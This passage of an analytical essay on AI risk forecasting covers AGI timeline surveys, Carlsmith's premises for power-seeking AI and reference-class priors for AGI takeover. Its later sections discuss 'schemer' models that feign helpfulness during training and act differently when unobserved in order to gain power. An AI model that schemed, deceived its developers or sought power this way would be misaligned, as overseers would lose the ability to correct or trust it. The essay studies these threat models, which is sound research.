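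One question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Another asked when "advanced AI" would arrive, defined as a single system that can pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in 100 hours of play or less.

| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date for advanced AI |
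|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 |
| AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 |

Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question and nine answered the other, so their row could easily have looked different with other participants.

The superforecasters' answers also depended on the wording. In a survey without prizes after the tournament, they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070 when the question defined it as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or a comparable transformation. They gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but 3% for the same event by 2100. A later deadline can't make an event less likely, so at least some of them weren't using one consistent timeline. The experts were less consistent, giving 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. A low number from such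 a survey is weak support for a low prior, because the same person might have given a much higher number if the question had been worded differently.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to four AI results that later happened. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

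| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If we treat the four results as independent, we can multiply the ratios between the columns, and the record favours the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But better language models helped with all four tests. If the four results amount to one piece of evidence, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1.

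Someone who trusted both groups equally in 2022 would have averaged their forecasts for the Bostrom question about AGI and got 5% by 2030. A ratio of 3 in the experts' favour raises that to 7%, and even a ratio of 65 raises it only to about 9%, because the experts themselves forecast about 9%. To go higher, she would have to conclude that the experts were too cautious about AGI as well, which comparing the two groups can't show.

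On other questions, both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so the results don't show that forecasters are generally too pessimistic. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat the two simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The institute also found no clear link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risks.

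Todd's review of more recent forecasts found much the same pattern for AI. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

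Todd attributes his early errors partly to not knowing whether the faster pace of progress that began in 2024 would last. He often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was reasonable but gave answers that were too low.

### Timelines in 2026

The best-known forecasts from 2026 seem to disagree by more than 20 years, but they are about different events.

| Forecast | Event | Condition | Date or probability |
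|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of its panel agrees that AGI exists | This happens before 2100 | Median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Same | Same | Median 2047 |
| Metaculus, easier question | "Weakly general" AI | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, harder question | First general AI system | None | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, Halstead | AI that companies would choose over all their human programmers | Progress as fast as technically feasible | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
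| Lifland and colleagues | AI that automates all white-collar work | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |

The institute's panel gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the panel put the chance at 25% before 2039, 50% before 2050 and 75% before 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives rough unconditional chances of 20%, 40% and 60%, so the unconditional chance reaches 50% around 2057. To reach the panel's 20% for 2039, someone who starts at 5% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5, compared with about 250 for someone who starts at 0.1%.

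Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from its users. Its median for the easier question was 2028 in October 2022 and still 2028 in Metaculus's question list in July 2026. Over the same period, its median for the harder question moved from 2040 to 2032. Hadshar places the tournament's "advanced AI" between the two questions in difficulty, so the superforecasters' date of 2060 was already at least 20 years later than Metaculus's forecast in 2022.

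The AI Futures Project's forecast for automated programmers can be approximated by hand. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that AI could replace all programmers once the speed-up reached about 20. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, until mid-2028. Starting from a speed-up of 1.04, which he considers roughly the lowest plausible value, takes about 44 months, until spring 2030. A 25-fold difference in today's extra speed thus moves the date by less than two years. Assuming a doubling time of ten months instead of five moves it by almost as much, so most of the argument should be about whether growth will continue at this rate.

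Halstead's own model gave 70% by 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035. He thought the model was too confident, partly because of problems nobody had thought of yet, so he lowered both figures. In November, *Quickly, There's No Time* put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while Lifland and colleagues considered it likely.

### What forecasting errors imply for priors

No forecast of AGI has been scored as a success, so the forecasting record tests priors about AGI only indirectly. A person could predict every benchmark score correctly and still give AGI by 2036 a very low probability, because she thinks reliable work over months needs something benchmarks don't measure. The failed benchmark forecasts count against her only if the reasoning behind her low prior also gave low probabilities to results that have since happened.

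We can apply this test to the argument from simplicity. If greater capability makes an agent less probable, the argument should also have lowered the probability of systems that win gold at the Olympiad, and by a large factor if each added bit of complexity halves the probability. Suppose someone in 2022 gave equal weight to two rules. The first gave AI a 10% chance of gold by 2025. The second applied a steep complexity discount and gave it a 0.01% chance. After July 2025, the weight on the second rule should have fallen from 50% to about 0.1%.

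A defender can reply that the discount is small up to the level of an Olympiad medallist and steep only above it. This is consistent with the record, but she needs a reason for placing the steep part just beyond what AI has already done. If she moves it after each new result, her rule makes no testable predictions.

The record counts just as much against very high probabilities for the next year or two. Most forecasters underestimated AI, but the AI Futures Project found that progress had been only 70–90% as fast as in its own scenario, *AI 2027*. A forecaster who had responded to the superforecasters' failures by adopting the most aggressive timeline she could find would have overestimated progress. The tournament's next large group of questions, including the one about Bostrom, resolves in 2030.

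## Carrying the prior into a risk estimate

To estimate the risk from AI, a forecaster needs both the probability that a highly capable agent will exist by some date and the probability of a catastrophe at each level of capability. An agent that can run a small business is much less dangerous than one that outperforms every human expert.

### Adding up the levels

Let P(*i*) be the probability that level *i* is the highest that any system reaches by the date, and let *r*ᵢ be the chance of a catastrophe in that case. The total risk is

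risk = P(1) × *r*₁ + P(2) × *r*₂ + P(3) × *r*₃ + …

The probabilities have to be for the *highest* level reached, so that each future counts only once. Each conditional risk covers everything that happens on the way to that level, including disasters that weaker systems cause.

Here is a made-up example with three levels:

| Highest level reached | Probability | Risk in that case | Contribution to the total |
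|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| 2 | 30% | 2% | 0.60% |
| 3 | 10% | 20% | 2.00% |
| All levels | 100% | | 2.66% |

Level 3 is the least probable, but it supplies three quarters of the total.

Suppose an argument about complexity persuades the forecaster to lower level 3 from 10% to 1%. She has to reassign the other nine percentage points, and she moves them to level 2. Her total risk estimate is now 0.06% + 0.78% + 0.20%, or 1.04%. The most dangerous outcome is ten times less probable, but the total risk has fallen only by a factor of about 2.6. Dividing her whole estimate by ten would have given 0.27%, which is far too low.

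The same sum can also use the probabilities of reaching *at least* each level. In the example, every future reaches level 1, so

risk = *r*₁ + P(at least 2) × (*r*₂ − *r*₁) + P(at least 3) × (*r*₃ − *r*₂)

With the original numbers, this is 0.1% + 0.76% + 1.8%, or 2.66% again. Her discount changes only the last term, from 1.8% to 0.18%. A discount on a level therefore lowers the total in proportion to the difference in risk between that level and the one below it. If level 2 had carried a risk of 18% instead of 2%, moving the same nine points would have lowered the total only from about 7.5% to 7.3%.

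### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) made a more detailed estimate of this kind. He considers "advanced, planning, strategically aware" (APS) systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. He worries that such a system would find power useful for almost any goal, so it might resist human control if its goals were even slightly wrong.

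He gave each premise a probability of being true by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones hold.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
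| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

He would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises. In May 2022, he reported that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises. A higher probability of APS systems can't explain the whole change, because even certainty about the first premise would have raised the product only to 7.9%. He must have become more worried about what happens once such systems are possible, or about scenarios outside the six premises.

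The capability prior applies to Carlsmith's first premise, and he encourages readers to replace his 65% with their own number. His probabilities for the other five premises multiply to 7.9%, so a reader who gives APS systems a 10% chance by 2070 gets a total risk of 0.8%. She can't simply use a prior for AGI, though, because an APS system needs more skill than AGI in a few areas and could be useless in others. It must also plan, which AGI needn't do.

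### How a discount gets in twice

Capability also affects the later premises. Carlsmith gives the fourth premise 65% rather than something higher partly because the misaligned systems might have limited capabilities and therefore do less damage. Whether power-seeking disempowers humanity also depends on how capable the systems are.

Suppose a forecaster thinks highly capable agents are very unlikely and lowers the first premise from 65% to 6.5%. The total falls to 0.5%. She still has this in mind at the fourth and fifth premises, so she imagines weak agents and halves both probabilities. The total is now 0.13%. But those premises already assume that APS systems are possible, and the weak agents she is imagining wouldn't qualify.

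It can be legitimate to lower the probabilities of the later premises somewhat. In the example with three levels, suppose that level 2 is the threshold for an APS system. Before the discount, the chance that somebody reaches at least level 2 is 40%, and the risk if somebody does is 6.5%. Discounting level 3 leaves the chance at 40% but lowers the risk to about 2.5%, because systems that reach the threshold are now much less likely to be far above it. In this case, the whole discount belongs in the later premises. A forecaster can get this right by applying the discount once, to the probabilities of the levels, and then calculating both the chance and the risk from the result.

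When AI reaches a level can also affect the risk at that level. Carlsmith points out that if capabilities increase very rapidly, people have less time to learn from smaller failures and correct them. So evidence that AI will reach level 3 sooner may be a reason to raise *r*₃ as well as P(3). Raising both doesn't count the evidence twice, because speed affects both the chance of reaching the level by the date and the time available to prepare for it.

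Carlsmith knew that splitting an argument into many premises can bias the answer, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. As a check, he condensed the argument into three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. He doubted that this helped much, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and he says even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also worried that the people he talked to most about these questions were mostly already concerned about them. The breakdown into premises is therefore more useful than the 5% total, because it lets two people who disagree find which premise accounts for their disagreement.

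### Reference classes for the damage

Davidson used reference classes to estimate when AGI might arrive, and forecasters can also use them to estimate how much damage it might do. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) looked for past events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AGI and recorded how often they led to extinction, or how large a share of resources the newcomer took. The table gives his averages for extinction within 50 years.

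| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent or capable species | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Damage from AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Other proposed threats, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

His priors for human extinction from AGI by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with a mean of about 0.03% or 4% depending on the averaging method. His priors for the share of current human resources that AGI will control range from 5% to 60%, with a mean of 16% to 26%. This second set comes from reference classes such as the share of land that humans use and the share of the economy that governments and companies control.

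The hundredfold gap between 0.03% and 4% comes almost entirely from using different kinds of average. If one class implies a risk of 10% and another a risk of 0.001%, their arithmetic mean is about 5% and their geometric mean is about 0.1%. Forecasters often use a geometric mean to combine several people's opinions. But someone who thinks one of the classes is the right guide but doesn't know which should use the arithmetic mean, weighted by how likely each class is to be right, because a 50% chance that the risk is 10% already makes the risk at least 5%.

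The species class gets the most weight, and its prior depends heavily on which species are counted. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans reached them, so if humans are the only relevant case, the prior is 50%. But Freitas-Groff notes that other fairly intelligent species don't seem to have caused any extinctions. If he spreads the human figure over the eight species of great ape, he gets 6.25%, and if he spreads it over about 450 species of primate, he gets 0.11%. All three figures use the same extinction data, so choosing among them requires judging whether superhuman AGI would resemble a human or a typical primate, which is close to what the forecaster is trying to find out.

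The class of threatening inventions has a different weakness. No invention has caused human extinction, so the estimate depends on an assumption like the ones behind Laplace's rule. Freitas-Groff starts with half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary survival. After *n* harmless inventions, the chance that the next one causes extinction is 0.5/(*n* + 1), which is about 6% after seven inventions and 0.6% after 81. Grouping the same inventions into a few broad categories therefore gives a far higher risk estimate than listing them separately.

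At least one of his averages is also wrong. He reports a mean of 30.5% for the share of the economy that AI might control within 50 years, but the lowest estimate that went into it was 34.3%. A weighted average can't be lower than all the numbers it averages. This is a reason to rely on his wide ranges rather than on the means.

Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and non-academic and encourages readers to adjust the priors by intuition. He also warns that his two ranges measure different things. The range for extinction leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, while the range for AGI controlling a large share of resources includes futures in which that control benefits people. He expects the existential risk to lie between the two. He concludes that the probabilities are too high for concern about AGI to be a case of Pascal's mugging, but that most of his classes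 don't support a risk above 50%.

Most of these classes describe what happens *after* a new species or technology has appeared, so his figures work best as conditional risks, like *r*₃ in the example. A forecaster who gives superhuman AGI a 50% chance of arriving early enough should halve them to get the total risk. If she treats a figure as the total risk, she implicitly assumes that AGI is certain to arrive.

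### The tournament's extinction forecasts

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction (defined as a population below 5,000) by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. For a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.1% and 12%.

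The two groups' extinction forecasts differed by a factor of eight, but very little of this came from disagreement about whether AGI would exist. Dividing each group's forecast by its probability that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2100 (75% for the superforecasters and 87% for the experts) puts the risk given AGI at about 0.5% for the superforecasters and 3.4% for the experts, a nearly sevenfold difference. The calculation is rough, because it divides one median by another and the 87% comes from only five people. But even if the experts' figure were 100%, its difference from the superforecasters' 75% would explain only a factor of 1.33.

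A forecaster therefore can't cite the superforecasters' 0.38% extinction forecast as support for a low prior on highly capable AI. The superforecasters thought AGI was likely this century but probably wouldn't kill everyone. Their poor record at forecasting AI benchmarks is only indirect evidence against the 0.38%, because the benchmark questions were about how fast AI would improve. The extinction forecast depends mostly on what people and AI systems would do afterwards.

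### Counting possible goals

A forecaster who worries about *r*₃ may meet a second argument from simplicity, which raises the risk estimate instead of lowering it. It concerns schemers, AI models that behave well during training because they want to gain power later. According to one version, which Carlsmith calls the counting argument, a model with almost any long-term goal could have a reason to scheme. A model that wants to produce hydrogen, or to solve mathematical problems forever, does best by pretending to be helpful until it is free to act. A model that honestly does what its developers want needs a much more specific goal. Among possible models that do equally well in training, there are therefore more schemers than honest models, so training seems likely to produce a schemer.

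Carlsmith doesn't fully trust this step, because training might favour honest models even if there are fewer of them. He puts more weight on a weaker version, that the many ways to become a schemer are only a reason to take scheming seriously until somebody explains why training would avoid it.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject both versions in a 2024 essay on the AI Optimists blog, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They construct a parallel argument about overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. In one experiment, researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers using only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. A function that fits those examples can give any of the 19,999 possible answers to each remaining problem. A function picked at random from these would answer about 0.005% of the new problems correctly.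 The counting argument therefore implies that the network will almost certainly fail, yet networks trained this way do learn to add.

Neural networks can represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on others. The researchers found many such networks, often close to the good ones in parameter space, but ordinary training didn't produce them. Belrose and Pope conclude that training is nothing like a random draw, and that the probability of schemers arising spontaneously is "perhaps 0.1% or less".

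They trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no known reason to favour one. The resulting probability depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. Dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives every event a 50% chance.

### The replies

A reader who commented on the essay objected that the addition example counts the wrong thing. Simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's parameters than complicated ones do, so someone who counts parameter settings instead of functions should expect networks to generalise. The reader considered counting and simplicity to be two ways of describing the same thing. For example, the description "the goal is", followed by random bits, is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness" and covers many more goals.

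This is a good answer to the claim that all counting arguments predict overfitting, but it doesn't show that training produces schemers, because each setting must now be weighted by how likely training is to find it. Another participant asked what the counting adds once those weights are included. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that its bias is close to 0.6, even though nearly all the possible values are wrong.

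The same participant pointed to an experiment in which an AI system played a video game where it had to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The system learned to go right rather than to look for the coin. The researchers fixed this by moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training games, even though an astronomical number of strange rules would have fitted those games equally well. The experiment gives some support to both sides, because the system learned the wrong goal when two goals fitted the data, but a small amount of varied data corrected it. It isn't evidence about schemers, because a system that plays a simple video game can't understand its training and deceive the people running it.

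*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, an essay from May 2026, adds an old puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. Suppose someone draws a random line across a circle, and we want the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if the line's two ends are random points on the edge, 1/2 if the line crosses a random radius at a right angle at a random point, and 1/4 if the line's midpoint is a random point inside the circle. Each method treats different things as equally likely, so the question has no answer until somebody says how the line is drawn. In the same way, "a random superintelligence" has no definite probability of being friendly until somebody describes the process that produces it.

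A critic of the essay replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable method. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments and drew an analogy to evolution. Perhaps only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution repeatedly produced intelligent animals with legs. We don't know how hard it is to set up a training process that reliably produces systems without the goal of killing us.

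By the end of the exchange, the two were closer than they first appeared. The author accepted that counting provides some evidence, but less of it the further the count is from how developers train real systems. The critic illustrated his view with numbers that he admitted were the first that came to mind. He started with odds of about 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ that a random superintelligent network would be friendly, and ended at perhaps 50% after accounting for the stages of training. If knowledge about training can move an estimate that far, the initial count hardly matters, and almost all of the disagreement should be about training.

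### Whether schemers have simpler goals

The other version of the argument is about the length of each model's description rather than the number of models. A schemer can have nearly any goal, so training could give it a very simple one. If training favours simplicity, this gives the schemer an advantage over a model that has to value something as complicated as honesty.

Carlsmith tries to estimate how large the advantage is. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model's capacity. A schemer can't save these parameters by leaving out the concept of honesty, because it has to understand honesty to fake it. It could save only on whatever connects a concept to its motivation. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, 50 bits are enough to pick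 out an average one. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal would save at most about 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion.

Whether a 50-bit difference in complexity is negligible depends on how simplicity affects which goal training produces. If simple goals help only because they free up parameters for other work, saving 50 parameters makes practically no difference. But under a rule that halves the probability for each added bit, 50 extra bits make a goal about 10¹⁵ times less probable. So the argument also needs a claim about how strongly training favours simplicity, which can't be derived from the number of bits alone.

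A very strong preference for simple goals would also have strange consequences. Carlsmith notes that if "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training should produce models with that goal even if they were trained only to collect gold coins. He is sceptical of this, and most people who worry about schemers expect a schemer's goals to be at least somewhat connected to what it did in training. Scheming also takes extra reasoning about when to behave and when to stop, which could make a schemer more complex even if its goal is simple.

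Belrose and Pope also object that calling schemers simple is circular if "simple" just means "likely". If it means what training favours, they think the evidence counts against schemers, because neural networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly. A schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that nobody is watching. This argument is suggestive but far from conclusive, since language models already respond very differently to small changes in a request, and a schemer could follow the same goal throughout while only its circumstances changed.

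### Using simplicity in both directions

Two arguments from simplicity could push a forecaster's estimate in opposite directions. One lowers the probability of highly capable agents because they are complex, and the other raises the probability that such agents will have dangerous goals because those goals are simple or numerous. The arguments are compatible because they apply to different factors in the sum, so she could believe both that level 3 is very improbable and that *r*₃ is very high.

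Someone estimating the risk has to apply the same rules to her prior for schemers and her prior for capable agents. If she dismisses schemers because training isn't a random draw, she can't then give capable agents a tiny prior because so few possible programs are capable. If she thinks the success of neural networks at addition refutes the argument from counting possible functions, it also refutes the argument from counting possible programs, since nearly all of those can't add.

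Rejecting the complexity discount while giving some weight to the worry about goals is easier to defend, because developers can directly measure performance but not goals. Suppose the panel of 100 switches and a meter, used earlier as a comparison for training, had ten more switches that didn't affect the meter. A person watching the meter would learn nothing about those ten. Similarly, if a schemer and an honest model behave identically in training, their scores can't be used to tell them apart.

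In that case, the relative probability of the two depends on whatever else influences training, so a forecaster has to investigate those influences. She can't find that probability by counting the settings of the ten switches, since somebody may have had a reason to leave them where they are. Real models also won't always behave identically. Developers can test them in unusual situations or examine their internal workings, and any difference they find is evidence.

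A forecaster estimating *r*₃ has already assumed that the system is highly capable. Some people doubt that a model could deceive its developers for long, because doing so requires planning and most possible networks can't plan. The reader who called counting and simplicity two sides of the same coin agreed that this would be a reason to doubt that a network could scheme, if we knew nothing else about it. But lowering *r*₃ because such abilities are rare would discount for that rarity twice, as can also happen in Carlsmith's later premises.

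The dispute about goals can affect the total risk as much as the prior for capability does. In the example with three levels, suppose the risk at level 3 is 50% if the system is a schemer and 5% if it isn't. A forecaster who gives schemers a probability of one third gets the original 20% for level 3 and a total risk of 2.66%. If she adopts Belrose and Pope's 0.1%, the risk at level 3 drops to about 5% and the total to 1.16%. Making level 3 ten times less probable reduced the total by nearly the same amount.
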